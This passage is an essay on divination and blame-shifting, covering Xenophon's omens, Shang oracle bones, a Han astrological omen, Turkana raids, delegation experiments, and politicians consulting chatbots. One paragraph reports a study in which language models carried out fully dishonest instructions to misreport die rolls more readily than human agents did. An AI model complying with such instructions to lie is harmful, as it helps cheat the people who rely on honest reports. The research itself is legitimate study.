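Xenophon was defending his own conduct in the *Anabasis*, which Flower thinks he probably wrote in the 360s BCE, more than thirty years after Kalpe. In 1893 the scholar Félix Dürrbach accused him of manipulating religion in the book as part of that defence. In the Kalpe episode, the bad signs give Xenophon an excuse for letting his men go hungry, and the slaughter of Neon's party proves him right. Dillon concludes that we can't know how Xenophon would have told the story if Neon had come back with food and wine.

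Xenophon was also making a religious point. He describes one of Dercylidas's officers, who attacked without waiting for good signs and was defeated and wounded, and a Spartan named Anaxibius, who ignored bad signs and died in an ambush. Such examples would lead a reader to conclude that ignoring omens was usually disastrous, but obeying them could be disastrous too. In 413 BCE the Athenian army at Syracuse delayed its retreat because it took a lunar eclipse as a bad omen, and the enemy destroyed it.

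Good omens were also hard to prove wrong. Near the end of the *Anabasis*, Xenophon trusts good omens and leads a raid on a Persian landowner, and the raid nearly ends in catastrophe. The Greeks later capture the man, mostly by luck, and Flower notes that Xenophon presents this as the fulfilment of the omens.

Even so, Xenophon's account had to be believable to Greeks who had seen many sacrifices. It is good evidence that soldiers could suspect a general of rigging the signs, that inviting witnesses was a reasonable answer, and that a commander could be expected to wait for days because a liver showed bad signs. We can't tell from it how often this happened. Historians had little reason to write about a general who got a good sign at the first attempt and marched off without incident. No full record of any army's consultations survives, so nobody can work out how often the signs went against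 what the general already wanted to do.

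## Shang kings and their oracle bones: divination as a source of authority

The late Shang kings, who ruled part of northern China from about 1250 to 1045 BCE, left a far larger record of their consultations than any Greek army. Their engravers carved details of the consultations into the bones and shells that the diviners had used, and about 150,000 inscribed pieces have been found near the last Shang capital, at Anyang. The king also read the signs himself, whereas Xenophon relied on a seer and invited his soldiers to watch. Many historians think this role helped make the king's rule acceptable. Historians can use the bones to ask whether his authority came from getting favourable answers or from being the person who could ask.

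### How a consultation ran

The diviners used the shoulder blade of an ox or the plastron, or flat belly shell, of a turtle. According to *Ancient and Early Imperial Chinese Philosophy*, they bored hollows into it and pressed a glowing metal brand into one hollow until the bone popped. They could use the same bone for several consultations, until it had no unused hollows left. Someone then carved an account of the rite, perhaps copying it from a draft on a material that has since rotted.

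A complete inscription has four parts, according to *Reading Oracle Bone Inscriptions* (Facts and Details). The preface gives the day and the diviner's name, the charge states the matter put to the spirits, the prognostication gives the king's forecast from the cracks, and the verification reports what happened. Engravers often left out the last two. *Decoding history's bones* (Wang and Shi, 2025) describes a museum piece with all four parts, from a divination in which King Wu Ding ordered a diviner named Que to predict his fortune.

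Que also divined about the pregnancy of Lady Hao, one of Wu Ding's consorts. In English, the inscription runs roughly like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Preface | Crack-making on *jiashen* day, Que divined: |
| Charge | Lady Hao will give birth, and it will be good. |
| Prognostication | The king read the cracks and said: If she gives birth on a *ding* day, it will be good. If she gives birth on a *geng* day, it will be very auspicious. |
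| Verification | On the thirty-first day, *jiayin*, she gave birth. It was not good. It was a girl. |

The other half of the shell has the negative version of the charge, that Lady Hao's childbirth would not be good. Diviners under Wu Ding often paired charges this way. Robert Eno, a historian whom Facts and Details quotes, points out that nothing in the grammar marks the charges as questions, though the pairs look like yes-or-no questions. "It will be good" may have been a proposal for the spirits to accept or reject, or partly a wish.

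A *ding* day and a *geng* day each came once every ten days, so the king's forecast covered only two days in ten. If births are equally likely on any day, there was an 80% chance that the child would arrive on a day he hadn't mentioned, as she did. The inscription records a disappointment, but the birth didn't strictly contradict his forecast. Only the birth of a girl on one of his two days would have done that, and the chance of it was about one in ten.

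Paired charges also gave the king room for judgement. Nobody now knows how he told a good crack from a bad one, but if each crack were equally likely to favour its charge or not, half of all pairs would conflict, with the cracks supporting both charges or neither. A Shang king could decide what such results meant, whereas the Azande threw them out and started again.

### The case for legitimation

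In an essay in Lackner's *Coping with the Future* (2018), the sinologist Martin Kern makes a strong case that the inscriptions served the king's authority. He starts by noting that the Shang cracked many bones without carving anything on them. Belief in divination explains why they cracked the bones, but not why they did the laborious work of carving some of them.

Kern interprets the appearance and repetition of some inscriptions as a way to advertise that the king could communicate with the spirits and that they approved of his actions. Historians call the most striking examples display inscriptions, which David Keightley, the leading American scholar of the bones, had discussed in the 1970s. They have large characters, and some carvings have traces of pigment. The positive and negative charges are often laid out symmetrically. Engravers also recorded the same divination on several bones,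 which added no information.

It is unclear, though, who would have seen this advertisement. Probably few people could read. Archaeologists don't know whether the court kept the bones above ground for generations or buried them after a few years. The bones would have made a poor archive in any case, because the engravers dated them only by a sixty-day cycle, which restarted about six times a year. The most likely audience was the diviners, the king's relatives and perhaps the ancestors themselves. But the relatives and diviners could have watched the king read the cracks, so the rite could have impressed them without any carving.

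In *Divination and Power*, Flad (2008) puts more weight on control of the practice, arguing that elaborate forms of divination can be crucial to state control. The Shang form was elaborate. It needed a steady supply of cattle and turtles, and people to clean and bore the bones, put the charges and carve the results. Notes on some of the shells record who sent them and how many, so outsiders who supplied turtles were contributing to a rite the king presided over.

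If only a diviner can say what the ancestors want, he has power over the king and can become his rival. The Shang arrangement reduced this danger because the diviner Que presented the charge, the statement to be tested by divination, but King Wu Ding pronounced the forecast.

It is harder to tell whether elaborate divination made kings powerful or powerful kings just had the resources for it. People in northern China had heated animal bones and read the cracks long before the Shang, usually with much less preparation and without a royal court, so bone divination alone doesn't create kings. If careful boring of the bones and specialist diviners appeared in a region before strong rulers did, that would suggest the rite contributed to their power, while the opposite order would suggest it was mostly a luxury. Flad's comparison of several regions is therefore more useful than evidence from Anyang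 alone, where elaborate divination and strong rulers were both already present when the inscriptions began.

The king's role also doesn't fit well with Boyer's idea of ostensive detachment. The crack seemed to be outside anyone's control, but the king interpreted it, and he had the largest interest in the answer. A government that presents a machine as impartial claims that nobody with an interest in the decision is making it. The Shang king did not claim this, so people who trusted his readings must have trusted his access to the spirits.

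### How the charges narrowed

Wu Ding asked about many things, including wars, harvests, dreams, childbirth and his own toothache. Kern writes that over the next eight reigns the charges became more formulaic and covered fewer topics, until most concerned the king's performance of sacrifices. Another standard late charge was that the next ten days would bring no disaster.

Keightley reported in 1988 that the answers changed too, with more unfavourable results on the early bones and only good fortune announced by the last kings. He connected this with rulers who felt more confident and more in control of their world. It could also have come from the court repeating the rite every ten days for two centuries. *Change and Standardization in Anyang*, a dissertation on the inscriptions, shows that the writing became increasingly regular over the same period, after varying a great deal under Wu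 Ding. The clerks may have standardized the forecasts along with the characters, without anybody deciding to flatter the king.

A hopeful routine charge is also unlikely to be proved wrong. Suppose a disaster strikes in one ten-day period out of ten. A king who always forecasts "no disaster" will be right 90% of the time, and he will never have to cancel anything. Wu Ding's forecasts about childbirth or rain on a particular day were much riskier. Narrowing divination to routine charges would therefore have protected the king's reputation even if the diviners never tampered with a bone.

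### Did the bones approve decisions already made?

Many charges involved no decision by the king, so they don't fit the simplest version of the legitimation theory, in which he decided what to do and then used the bones to approve it. The king couldn't choose whether it rained or whether Lady Hao had a boy. A forecast for the next ten days didn't commit him to anything either, though a bad one might lead him to offer a sacrifice.

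The theory does apply to charges about campaigns and sacrifices. It fits the late sacrifices best, because by then the court followed a fixed schedule of offerings to the royal ancestors, and a diviner who asked about the next one probably didn't expect the king to call it off. But Brooks (2018), in *Jou Evidence for Yi Divination*, cites a case from Keightley's work in which the Shang divined about a sacrifice and then did not offer it. The case shows that the court could still drop a sacrifice after divining about it, though not how often this happened or whether the reading was the reason.

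Counting the surviving bones would not reliably show what share of the charges concerned choices the king could still change, or how often the answer went against him. A single pit that archaeologists opened in 1936 held about 17,000 pieces, more than a tenth of everything found, and nearly all were from Wu Ding's reign. The totals therefore depend heavily on which pits survived and which ones people happened to dig up. Engravers also often omitted the king's forecast, so for many charges we don't know whether the answer was good or bad.

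Where an inscription records both a forecast and an outcome, Kern says, the king was almost always right, which he calls "a statistical impossibility". The exceptions all come from Wu Ding's reign. Even these, on Keightley's reading, don't directly record that the king was wrong. An inscription might record rain on days he hadn't named, for example, but not a dry day when he had forecast rain.

Luck can't explain such a record if the forecasts were as uncertain as coin tosses, since the chance of getting twenty in a row right would be less than one in a million. But the diviners didn't have to invent any outcomes if they recorded successes more often than failures. Suppose the king made 1,000 forecasts and half of them came true. If engravers recorded the outcome for one success in five and one failure in fifty, they would have carved 100 successes and 10 failures, and the king would appear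 to have been right 91% of the time.

Hong and Henrich's simulation included the same bias against reporting failures. In a village, this bias can arise because people find failures dull to retell. At the Shang court, one household controlled the carving, so the omissions could easily have been deliberate. They are also hard to reconcile with the information view, since a court that kept records to improve its methods would have needed the records of failures most.

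The art historian Robert Bagley objects that the king cannot have displayed inscriptions merely to advertise his success, because Lady Hao's shell records a disappointment. Kern answers that advertising was one purpose among several, and that a royal birth may have been too important to leave out. His answer is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to test, because any recorded failure could be explained as too important to omit. A better answer is that the king's forecast did not cover a *jiayin* day, so the engravers could record the girl's birth without contradicting him.

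### The right to consult

Some of Wu Ding's most impressive inscriptions contain bad news. In one, Que put the usual charge that the next ten days would bring no disaster. The king read the cracks and said there would be trouble and perhaps alarming news. On the fifth day a report came from the west that enemies had raided the borderlands and attacked two settlements.

This reading made the king look like a man whom the spirits had warned, and he could gain authority from it because he had asked the question and understood the answer. It would have been useless to him if he had wanted only approval, because it approved nothing and the raid was a defeat.

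A king could therefore gain authority from the bones in two ways. A favourable answer about a campaign might persuade reluctant allies to join it, but that benefit is limited to one decision and may vanish if the army loses. The right to consult the ancestors on everyone's behalf doesn't depend on any single answer, and lasts as long as people think that the ancestors matter and that nobody else has better access to them.

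If divination legitimated kings by giving them favourable readings, diviners should seldom have opposed them, and Wu Ding's unfavourable readings are a problem for the theory. But if kings gained authority from the right to consult the spirits, an occasional bad reading did them no harm and may have made the good ones more believable. Evidence that other people could consult the same spirits just as openly would count against this second version.

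Several groups of inscriptions record divinations for royal ladies and princes rather than for the king, and almost all of them seem to date from Wu Ding's reign or shortly afterwards. Kern notes that members of the immediate royal family still controlled all the inscribed texts found so far. Inscribed divination therefore seems to have been a privilege of the royal family at first. Later kings may have reserved it for themselves, which would fit well with the theory that divination legitimated their rule, or the later princes' bones may not have been found yet. Ordinary people may also have cracked bones without carving them, and we couldn't learn from those bones what they asked.

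The right to ask also came with obligations. If a divination traced the king's toothache to a dead ancestor, he owed that ancestor an offering. Other divinations tested proposals for how many cattle or human captives to kill. A king whose standing depended on hearing the ancestors could not easily ignore their answers in front of the diviners who had seen the cracks. He did have a good deal of control over which questions he asked, whereas a Han emperor had no control over the omen that appeared in the sky in 7 BCE.

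There is little reason to think that Wu Ding divined only for show. *The "Science" of the Ancestors* (Keightley 2001) treats Shang divination alongside curing and bronze-casting, practical activities from which the king wanted results. A king with toothache wants to know how to get rid of it, and he may also benefit from being seen to consult his ancestors about it.

Some later Chinese thinkers did separate the two. Hong mentions the scepticism of Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE, who wrote that people divine before important decisions to give those decisions a proper form, not because they will get what they seek. He said the gentleman regards such rites as ornament, while the common people think spirits are at work. But Xunzi lived about eight centuries after the Shang fell, and no inscription shows a Shang king thinking this way.

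The Zhou, who overthrew the Shang around 1045 BCE, continued to divine with bones and shells. If the rite gave rulers authority, a new dynasty had good reason to take it over. The Zhou would also have kept it if they simply thought it worked.

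## Who is blamed after a failure: a Han chancellor, Turkana raiders and laboratory experiments

Divination may have shielded leaders from blame, but two cases suggest that it could also endanger them. In 7 BCE a report about the planet Mars led to a Chinese chancellor's death, and among the Turkana, who herd livestock in northern Kenya, people blame a leader for a failed raid if he ignored a divination. Neither case shows a leader escaping blame because he obeyed the signs. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from experiments in which students spent money to punish each other for unfair choices.

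### Mars and the chancellor

Han dynasty astrologers dreaded a sign in which Mars seemed to stand still near Antares, a bright red star. They took it to mean that either the chancellor would fall from power or the emperor would die, according to *Politics Under the Influence of Astronomy in Ancient China* (Chang and Huang, 1990). When someone reported the sign in 7 BCE, Emperor Cheng held his chancellor, Zhai Fangjin, responsible and made him kill himself, a form of death the court treated as a privilege. The emperor died a few weeks later anyway.

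The sign never appeared. Chang and Huang calculated where Mars was at the time and found it between the constellations Corvus and Virgo, far from Scorpius. They conclude that somebody invented the report for a political purpose. They suggest that people may not have questioned it because they believed heaven could move a planet off its predicted course. That belief explains why a calculation wouldn't have saved Zhai, but anyone who could recognize Mars could have looked for it on a clear night. Perhaps those who knew the report was false thought it safer to keep quiet.

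This differs slightly from the usual blame-shifting, because none of the emperor's decisions had failed. There was no offence until the omen appeared, and by its accepted meaning only the emperor or his chancellor could be held responsible, with the emperor as judge.

Han doctrine allowed an emperor to blame himself for a bad sign in the sky, although one emperor sacrificed his chancellor instead. Chinese Text Project's *天文志*, the astronomy treatise in the dynasty's official history, compares such signs to shadows cast by bad government and advises a wise ruler who sees one to examine his own faults. In 178 BCE, according to the public historian Matthew McIntosh, Emperor Wen responded to a small partial eclipse with an edict saying that heaven sends such signs when a ruler lacks virtue or governs unjustly.

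Chang and Huang think Emperor Cheng acted because he feared for his own life. If so, he treated the omen as information, as Hong and Henrich would expect, and whoever invented the report used his belief against Zhai. The scheme depended on the emperor believing in the omen, but it could have worked even if nobody else did.

### A raid against the omens

Turkana leaders have less power than a Han emperor had, and more to fear from their followers. Leaders of settlements and age groups have influence but can't force anyone to obey, and a large raid may need several hundred volunteers. In one Turkana area, cattle raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men, according to *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020).

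Hong and Henrich cite that work for the claim that the Turkana blame a leader for a failed raid if he did not heed a divination. Handley and Mathew asked 759 people from four Kenyan herding peoples whether they agreed with 49 statements about proper conduct, nine of them about raiding. The answers are good evidence of what people think a leader ought to do, but weaker evidence of how anyone treated a particular leader after a particular raid.

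The claim also doesn't compare how people treat defeated leaders who obeyed a divination, those who ignored one, and those who never had one. We would need that comparison to judge whether divination shifts blame. Even if leaders get extra blame for ignoring the signs, obeying them may be no safer than having no diviner at all.

Suppose a leader whose raid fails loses 5 units of standing if there was no divination, 3 if he obeyed one, and 8 if he ignored one. He thinks a raid to the west has a one in four chance of failing and a raid to the east has a one in two chance.

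| Situation | Where he goes | Chance of failure | Expected loss of standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No divination | West | 25% | 1.25 |
| Signs favour the west | West | 25% | 0.75 |
| Signs favour the east | East | 50% | 1.5 |

When the signs favour the east, he would lose 2 on average (a quarter of 8) by going west, so he obeys, even though he thinks this doubles the risk of failure. If the signs favour each direction half the time, his average loss is about 1.13, slightly less than the 1.25 without a diviner. But his raids now fail 37.5% of the time instead of 25%, so shifting blame can benefit the leader while harming the men who follow him.

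The penalty for ignoring the signs could also explain why divination persisted, as Elster said a functional explanation must. A leader who privately thought the diviner was useless would still have a good reason to obey him. But then the followers' belief sustains the practice, and the leader may gain nothing from it.

Ritual advisers can attract blame themselves. Nation.Africa's *How elders fan conflict in the north* reports that raiders among the Pokot, neighbours of the Turkana, seek the blessing of elders. After a series of attacks around Kapedo, on the border between the two peoples, the Kenyan government linked the violence to oaths given to the raiders. The government objected as an outsider, and to the raids rather than to bad advice. It still called the raiders criminals, so blaming the elders didn't excuse them.

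### Putting a price on blame

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether letting someone else decide reduces blame when everything else is held constant. They put students in Zurich into anonymous groups of four, each with a decider, a possible delegate and two recipients. Each group had 20 points to divide, either fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the decider and the delegate and 1 for each recipient.

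The decider could choose a division or hand the choice to the delegate, who then had to make it. One recipient, picked at random, could pay 1 point to take away up to 7 points from the other players. The recipients said in advance what they would do in every possible situation. A point was worth 3 Swiss francs, or about $2.40 at the time.

The main version had 144 participants, 72 of them recipients. In another version, with 132 participants, the decider could hand the choice to a computerized die instead of a person. The table shows the average number of points recipients took away after an unfair division.

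| Version | Who chose the unfair division | Taken from the decider | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person available | Decider | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Person available | Delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Die available | Decider | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die available | Die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Deciders who let another person make the unfair choice lost 69% fewer points than deciders who made it themselves. Recipients took about 5 points in total either way, but when the decider delegated, they took most of them from the delegate, even though the decider could have guaranteed a fair division.

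Deciders who delegated also ended up with more points on average. Delegates chose the unfair division 40% of the time, so a decider who delegated could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24), or about 5.93 points, where 0.24 is the average punishment when the delegate chose the fair division. Deciders who chose the unfair division themselves ended up with 4.73 points, and those who chose the fair one with 4.80.

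The students seem to have understood this, since 56% of deciders delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 17% when nobody could. Bartling and Fischbacher also had 96 students play ten rounds in changing groups, to see whether recipients would learn to punish deciders who delegated. Recipients kept sparing them, and the share of deciders who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. A ruler who consults a diviner before every campaign might likewise keep escaping blame, although his subjects, unlike the students, know whom they are dealing with.

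### When chance decides

The die resembles a cracked bone more than the delegate does. It gave the unfair division with a probability of 0.4, which matched the behaviour of the human delegates, though the students didn't know that. Deciders who used the die and got the unfair division lost 36% fewer points than those who chose it themselves. So chance gives some protection, but only about half as much as a person does.

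Total punishment stayed about the same when the decider delegated to a human. With the die, it fell from 4.99 points to 3.66, because recipients punished the decider a little less and barely punished the second player, who had not chosen anything.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain most of their results with a simple measure of responsibility. A player is responsible for an unfair division to the extent that his action made it more likely, and chance is never responsible. Based on the choices players made in the main version, the probability of an unfair division was 39% before anyone acted, 40% once the decider delegated, and 100% once the delegate chose it. The decider therefore accounts for 1 of the 61 percentage points of increase, or about 2% of the responsibility. Recipients gave deciders a quarter of the punishment, which is more than their share of responsibility under this measure.

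The measure is even less reliable for the die. In that version, the probability of an unfair division before anyone acted was 49%, because more deciders were selfish. Rolling the die reduced it to 40%, so by this measure the decider should get no blame. If recipients had expected fewer selfish deciders and put the initial probability at 35%, he should get all of it. Actual punishment fell between these two predictions. Bartling and Fischbacher found that their measure, using expectations collected from a separate group of students, predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions. But it seems too all-or-nothing to describe how people judge someone who leaves a decision to chance.

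Luck also mattered a great deal. A decider who rolled the die lost 2.98 points if the result was unfair and 0.56 if it was fair, although the choice was the same. A commander who marched despite bad omens and won would presumably have faced little blame.

### Whether a diviner can take the blame

A human diviner might absorb blame, like the delegate, or mostly not, like the die, probably depending on how much he appears to decide. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl 2013) extends the Zurich experiment by letting the intermediary choose only between two unfair outcomes. Recipients still punished him more than if the decider had chosen directly, and they punished the decider less. But they did not punish an intermediary more when he could only start a random draw.

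If this carries over to divination, an Ndembu diviner who interprets a basket of objects can draw blame away from his clients, but an Azande operator who only gives poison to a fowl cannot. Boyer's ostensive detachment would then be a disadvantage for leaders, because a diviner who convinces people that the verdict isn't his is less useful as a scapegoat. A leader could still benefit if people held a god responsible, since they can't punish a god.

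Delegating only the announcement of a decision can backfire. Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame* reports an experiment in which either the decision-maker or a spokesperson told recipients about the division. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for an unfair division if the spokesperson announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the message.

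That result doesn't contradict the Zurich one, because the decision-maker made the decision and delegated only the announcement. It does suggest a risk for leaders who used seers. The soldiers at Kalpe who suspected Xenophon believed his seer was announcing Xenophon's own choice. If they were going to believe that, he was better off inviting them to watch the sacrifice than leaving the announcement to the seer.

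### Feeling less responsible and behaving worse

The evidence so far shows that observers blame a decision-maker less when another person makes the choice, and that the reduction is smaller when a die makes it. Handing over the choice may also make the decision-maker feel less responsible or behave worse. People often confuse these three effects, but any of them can occur without the others. A general might feel terrible about a defeat that nobody blames him for, and a king who feels no guilt may still govern well because he fears a revolt.

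In the Zurich experiment, when punishment was possible, deciders who could delegate avoided a lot of blame without making unfair outcomes more common. The division was unfair in 38% of groups when the decider couldn't delegate and 39% when he could. Some of those who delegated would otherwise have been selfish, others would have been fair, and the delegates were fair more often than not. Without punishment, the share of unfair divisions rose from 65% to 80% when deciders could delegate, but with only about 35 groups in each version, this could easily be chance.

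An earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, which Bartling and Fischbacher summarize, gives clearer evidence of worse behaviour. Delegation led to more unfair outcomes, partly because delegates served the interests of the people who had appointed them. Hamman and colleagues explain this by saying that the decider feels less responsible and the delegate feels he is only following orders. They inferred these feelings from the measured outcomes, and people might also delegate to keep up appearances.

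The best evidence that chance can worsen behaviour comes from experiments in which people could hide behind it. Andreoni and Bernheim had a computer sometimes impose an outcome that was bad for the recipient, who couldn't tell whether the computer or the other player had chosen it. Players tended to take advantage of this by choosing the bad outcome themselves. This suggests that they cared about how they looked, but they need not have felt any less responsible. A ruler who secretly influences an omen is in a similar position, while one who sincerely obeys it has not behaved badly.

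### When a machine decides

Experiments have produced different results on how much using a machine reduces blame. A machine, like the die, has no intentions to resent and no money to lose, so it might affect blame as the die did, but people also know that somebody built it and somebody chose to use it.

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, a laboratory experiment published in 2022, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found that decision-makers who delegated a task to a machine avoided punishment for harm to others more easily than those who delegated it to a person. The Zurich results would suggest the opposite, since there a person gave more protection than a device.

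An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers suggests that using a machine can also bring more blame. In *Rage against the machine*, from 2018, Gogoll and Uhl asked people to judge others who had handed a machine a task that affected a third party. The observers were rather critical of this choice, and neither a lack of trust in the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained why. The two findings could both hold if people dislike the decision to use a machine but, once harm has occurred, find it hard to be as angry with the person who made it. Testing that would require one experiment that measured both judgements on the same task.

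The evidence that machines make people *feel* less responsible is weaker. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2019), participants decided jointly with either another person or a machine how to divide money. Those paired with a machine reported about as much responsibility and guilt as those paired with a person, and their choices differed only slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. This counts against the idea that sharing a decision with a machine eases guilt more than sharing it with a person, but it doesn't rule out that sharing with either one eases guilt.

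Worse behaviour has the strongest support of the three. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so people could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they instead set a machine's general goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, only 12 to 16% asked for honest reports. People who had to write an explicit rule for the machine cheated much less than those who set a goal, seemingly because setting a goal let people get a dishonest result without spelling out the lie.

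Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or a human agent. People didn't consistently ask the model to cheat more often than they asked the human, but the models were much more likely than the human agents to carry out a fully dishonest instruction. So some of the harm came from the models' compliance with instructions rather than from any change in the people giving them. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

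Nobody in the die-roll task faced punishment, so those who cheated were not trying to escape other people's blame. They may have been protecting their opinion of themselves. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for blame-shifting, though it is probably the best known of the group.

### Ignoring a machine's advice

Leaders who consult an AI system usually still make the decision themselves, as the Turkana leader does. A radiologist who misses something on a scan faces a similar problem to his. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), 1,334 American adults acted as jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer.

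| | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

This study includes all three situations that the Turkana evidence lacks. Overruling a correct AI warning increased the blame on radiologists considerably, and by much more than agreeing with an AI system that was also wrong reduced it. That reduction was about 6 percentage points for the brain bleed and less than 2 for lung cancer, and neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

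A radiologist who understood this would have a reason to report whatever the machine flagged, even when he thought the machine was wrong. In the raid example, the leader gained a little on average from having a diviner, because I assumed that obedience cut his blame from 5 to 3. If obedience gives almost no protection, having a diviner only hurts him.

The jurors may have been reacting to evidence rather than to disobedience. The machine found the bleed, which showed that it could be found and made the radiologist look careless for missing it. A Turkana leader who ignored a warning and then lost men also looks careless, but only to people who think the diviner could have known about the danger.

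Judges seem to be in a different position. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two survey experiments on representative American samples for *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024). They expected people to blame a judge less for a bad decision that followed an algorithm's recommendation, and more for one that went against it. They found neither effect overall, and the algorithm made no more difference than other sources of advice. People may see a judge's job as exercising judgement and a radiologist's as finding what is on the scan. If so, a political leader is probably more like the judge, though no experiment mentioned here tested one.

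### From a few francs to a kingdom

A recipient in Zurich could take at most 21 francs from anyone, whereas Chancellor Zhai lost his life. The results still have some value despite the small stakes, because the students' choices changed sharply when punishment became possible, but there are more specific reasons to be careful about applying them to rulers.

The Zurich deciders were selfish, whereas a general who loses a battle has usually made a mistake that hurts him as well. People may excuse a mistake made on good advice more readily than a selfish act carried out through a middleman. If so, the experiment underestimates how well divination protected sincere leaders whose followers believed in it. On the other hand, the students knew the rules and could not suspect the decider of loading the die. Soldiers often did suspect their generals of rigging the divination, and it gave a general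 no protection when they did.

People with more at stake do seem to think that blame can be shifted. Bartling and Fischbacher mention political scientists who argue that legislators hand unpopular tasks to agencies to avoid blame, and that governments let the International Monetary Fund take the blame for harsh policies. They also quote a consulting firm that advertised temporary executives who could make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership would start "untainted". These examples show that leaders try to shift blame, but not how often they succeed.

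The biggest difference between these cases is whether the people who suffer from a decision can punish the person who made it. In the laboratory they always could, but a Han emperor's subjects could not, so he needed less protection and had more freedom to choose who would suffer. We should therefore expect leaders to use divination to avoid blame mainly where followers can remove or desert them, as in Xenophon's army or a Turkana raid.

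In democratic Athens, the assembly was both decision-maker and judge. The historian Thucydides writes that after the Athenian army perished in Sicily in 413 BCE, the citizens turned on the politicians who had promoted the expedition and on the seers and oracle-readers who had encouraged them to expect victory. He adds that the citizens behaved as though they had not voted for the expedition themselves.

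## Political leaders who consult chatbots: Sweden and the United Kingdom

Athenian seers made their predictions in public, so the citizens knew whom to blame after the defeat in Sicily. When a politician consults a chatbot, usually nobody else sees the question or the answer. Two exceptions date from 2025. In March the British government released questions that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT, and in August the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper about his own use of chatbots. In October 2026 South Korea's president, unlike Kyle and Kristersson, tried to win an argument with a chatbot's answer, and his opponents responded by consulting the same chatbot.

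### Kristersson's second opinion

In an interview published by the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* on 3 August 2025, Kristersson said that he used AI tools quite often, if only for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes his examples: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Euronews' *Primeiro-ministro sueco usa IA para tomar decisões no governo* (2025) identifies the tools as ChatGPT and Le Chat, a French service, and reports his view that they don't replace political decisions. His spokesman said that Kristersson used them for general analysis and preliminary assessments, and that no security-sensitive information went into them.

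His first question is a request for information. The second is closer to what Moore thought divination did for the Naskapi, since a leader who regularly asks it may be less likely to repeat whatever worked last time. But asking it doesn't randomize his decisions. The answer depends on the model's training text and on how he words the question, and he can ignore it. The caribou also had no access to the bone the Naskapi consulted, while a rival who wanted to predict his next move could put the same question to the same chatbot and get a broadly similar answer.

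Advice can coordinate people or legitimize a decision only if it has an audience, and these answers had none. Kristersson described the kind of thing he asks but not a decision that an answer had changed or justified. William Lyon Mackenzie King, Canada's prime minister during the Second World War, also sought advice in private. He consulted mediums for years, and most Canadians learned of it only after his death. Hidden advice couldn't make his decisions more acceptable to others, so he presumably wanted guidance or comfort for himself. Similarly, the simplest reading of Kristersson's habit is that he wanted to know what he might have missed.

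Commentators criticized the prime minister after he disclosed his chatbot use. Euronews reports that the newspaper *Aftonbladet* called it a craze promoted by economic elites, and that the computer scientist Simone Fischer-Hübner warned about leaks of sensitive data. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, said that such systems have no political opinions and merely rephrase the views in their training text. She expected that relying on them for simple things would lead to overconfidence. Gizmodo's *Prime Minister of Sweden Dragged for Admitting He Uses ChatGPT* quotes Dignum's objection, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT", and the complaint by *Aftonbladet*'s Signe Krantz that AI "mostly guesses".

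Dignum's objection is about who has the authority to govern, so it would still apply if the answers were perfectly accurate. But Swedes didn't vote for the prime minister's civil servants or the books he reads either. The objection is strong if chatbot answers settle his decisions in practice, but nobody has shown that they do. It does indicate that at least some people see a leader's decisions as less legitimate if the leader consults a chatbot. It is unclear whether ordinary voters agreed.

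Politicians also use chatbots to help them write. Later in August, Kristersson's deputy, Ebba Busch, apologized for using a quotation made up by an AI system in a speech, according to the OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025). The AI's role may have shielded her from some blame, but she still had to apologize.

### Seven questions from Peter Kyle

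The British case is better documented because the record includes the actual questions. In January 2025, Kyle told PoliticsHome, in *Tech Secretary Says He Will Take The Flak*, that he often used ChatGPT to understand where an innovation came from and who was behind it. He called it "a very good tutor". On 14 January, somebody requested his entire ChatGPT history under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see official records.

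Kyle's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), refused a request for his ChatGPT history. DSIT's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) explains that his account mixed private and official conversations, and only the official ones counted as government records. Separating them would cost more than the legal limit of £600. The refusal included wording for a narrower request that would succeed, and DSIT received a request in exactly those words the same day. *New Scientist* obtained the records and was the first to report the story, in March.

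DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and then which of them had the most listeners. He asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. He asked what digital inclusion means, and then for its definition. He also asked for an explanation of antimatter for someone without a scientific background and a short way to explain "quantum".

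Most of this is preparation for talking to the public. The question about digital inclusion was asked twice. The first answer came with a list of five elements, and the second was a single paragraph, which is easier to use in a speech. So the repetition probably wasn't a check on accuracy, though it may resemble a Greek general's second sacrifice.

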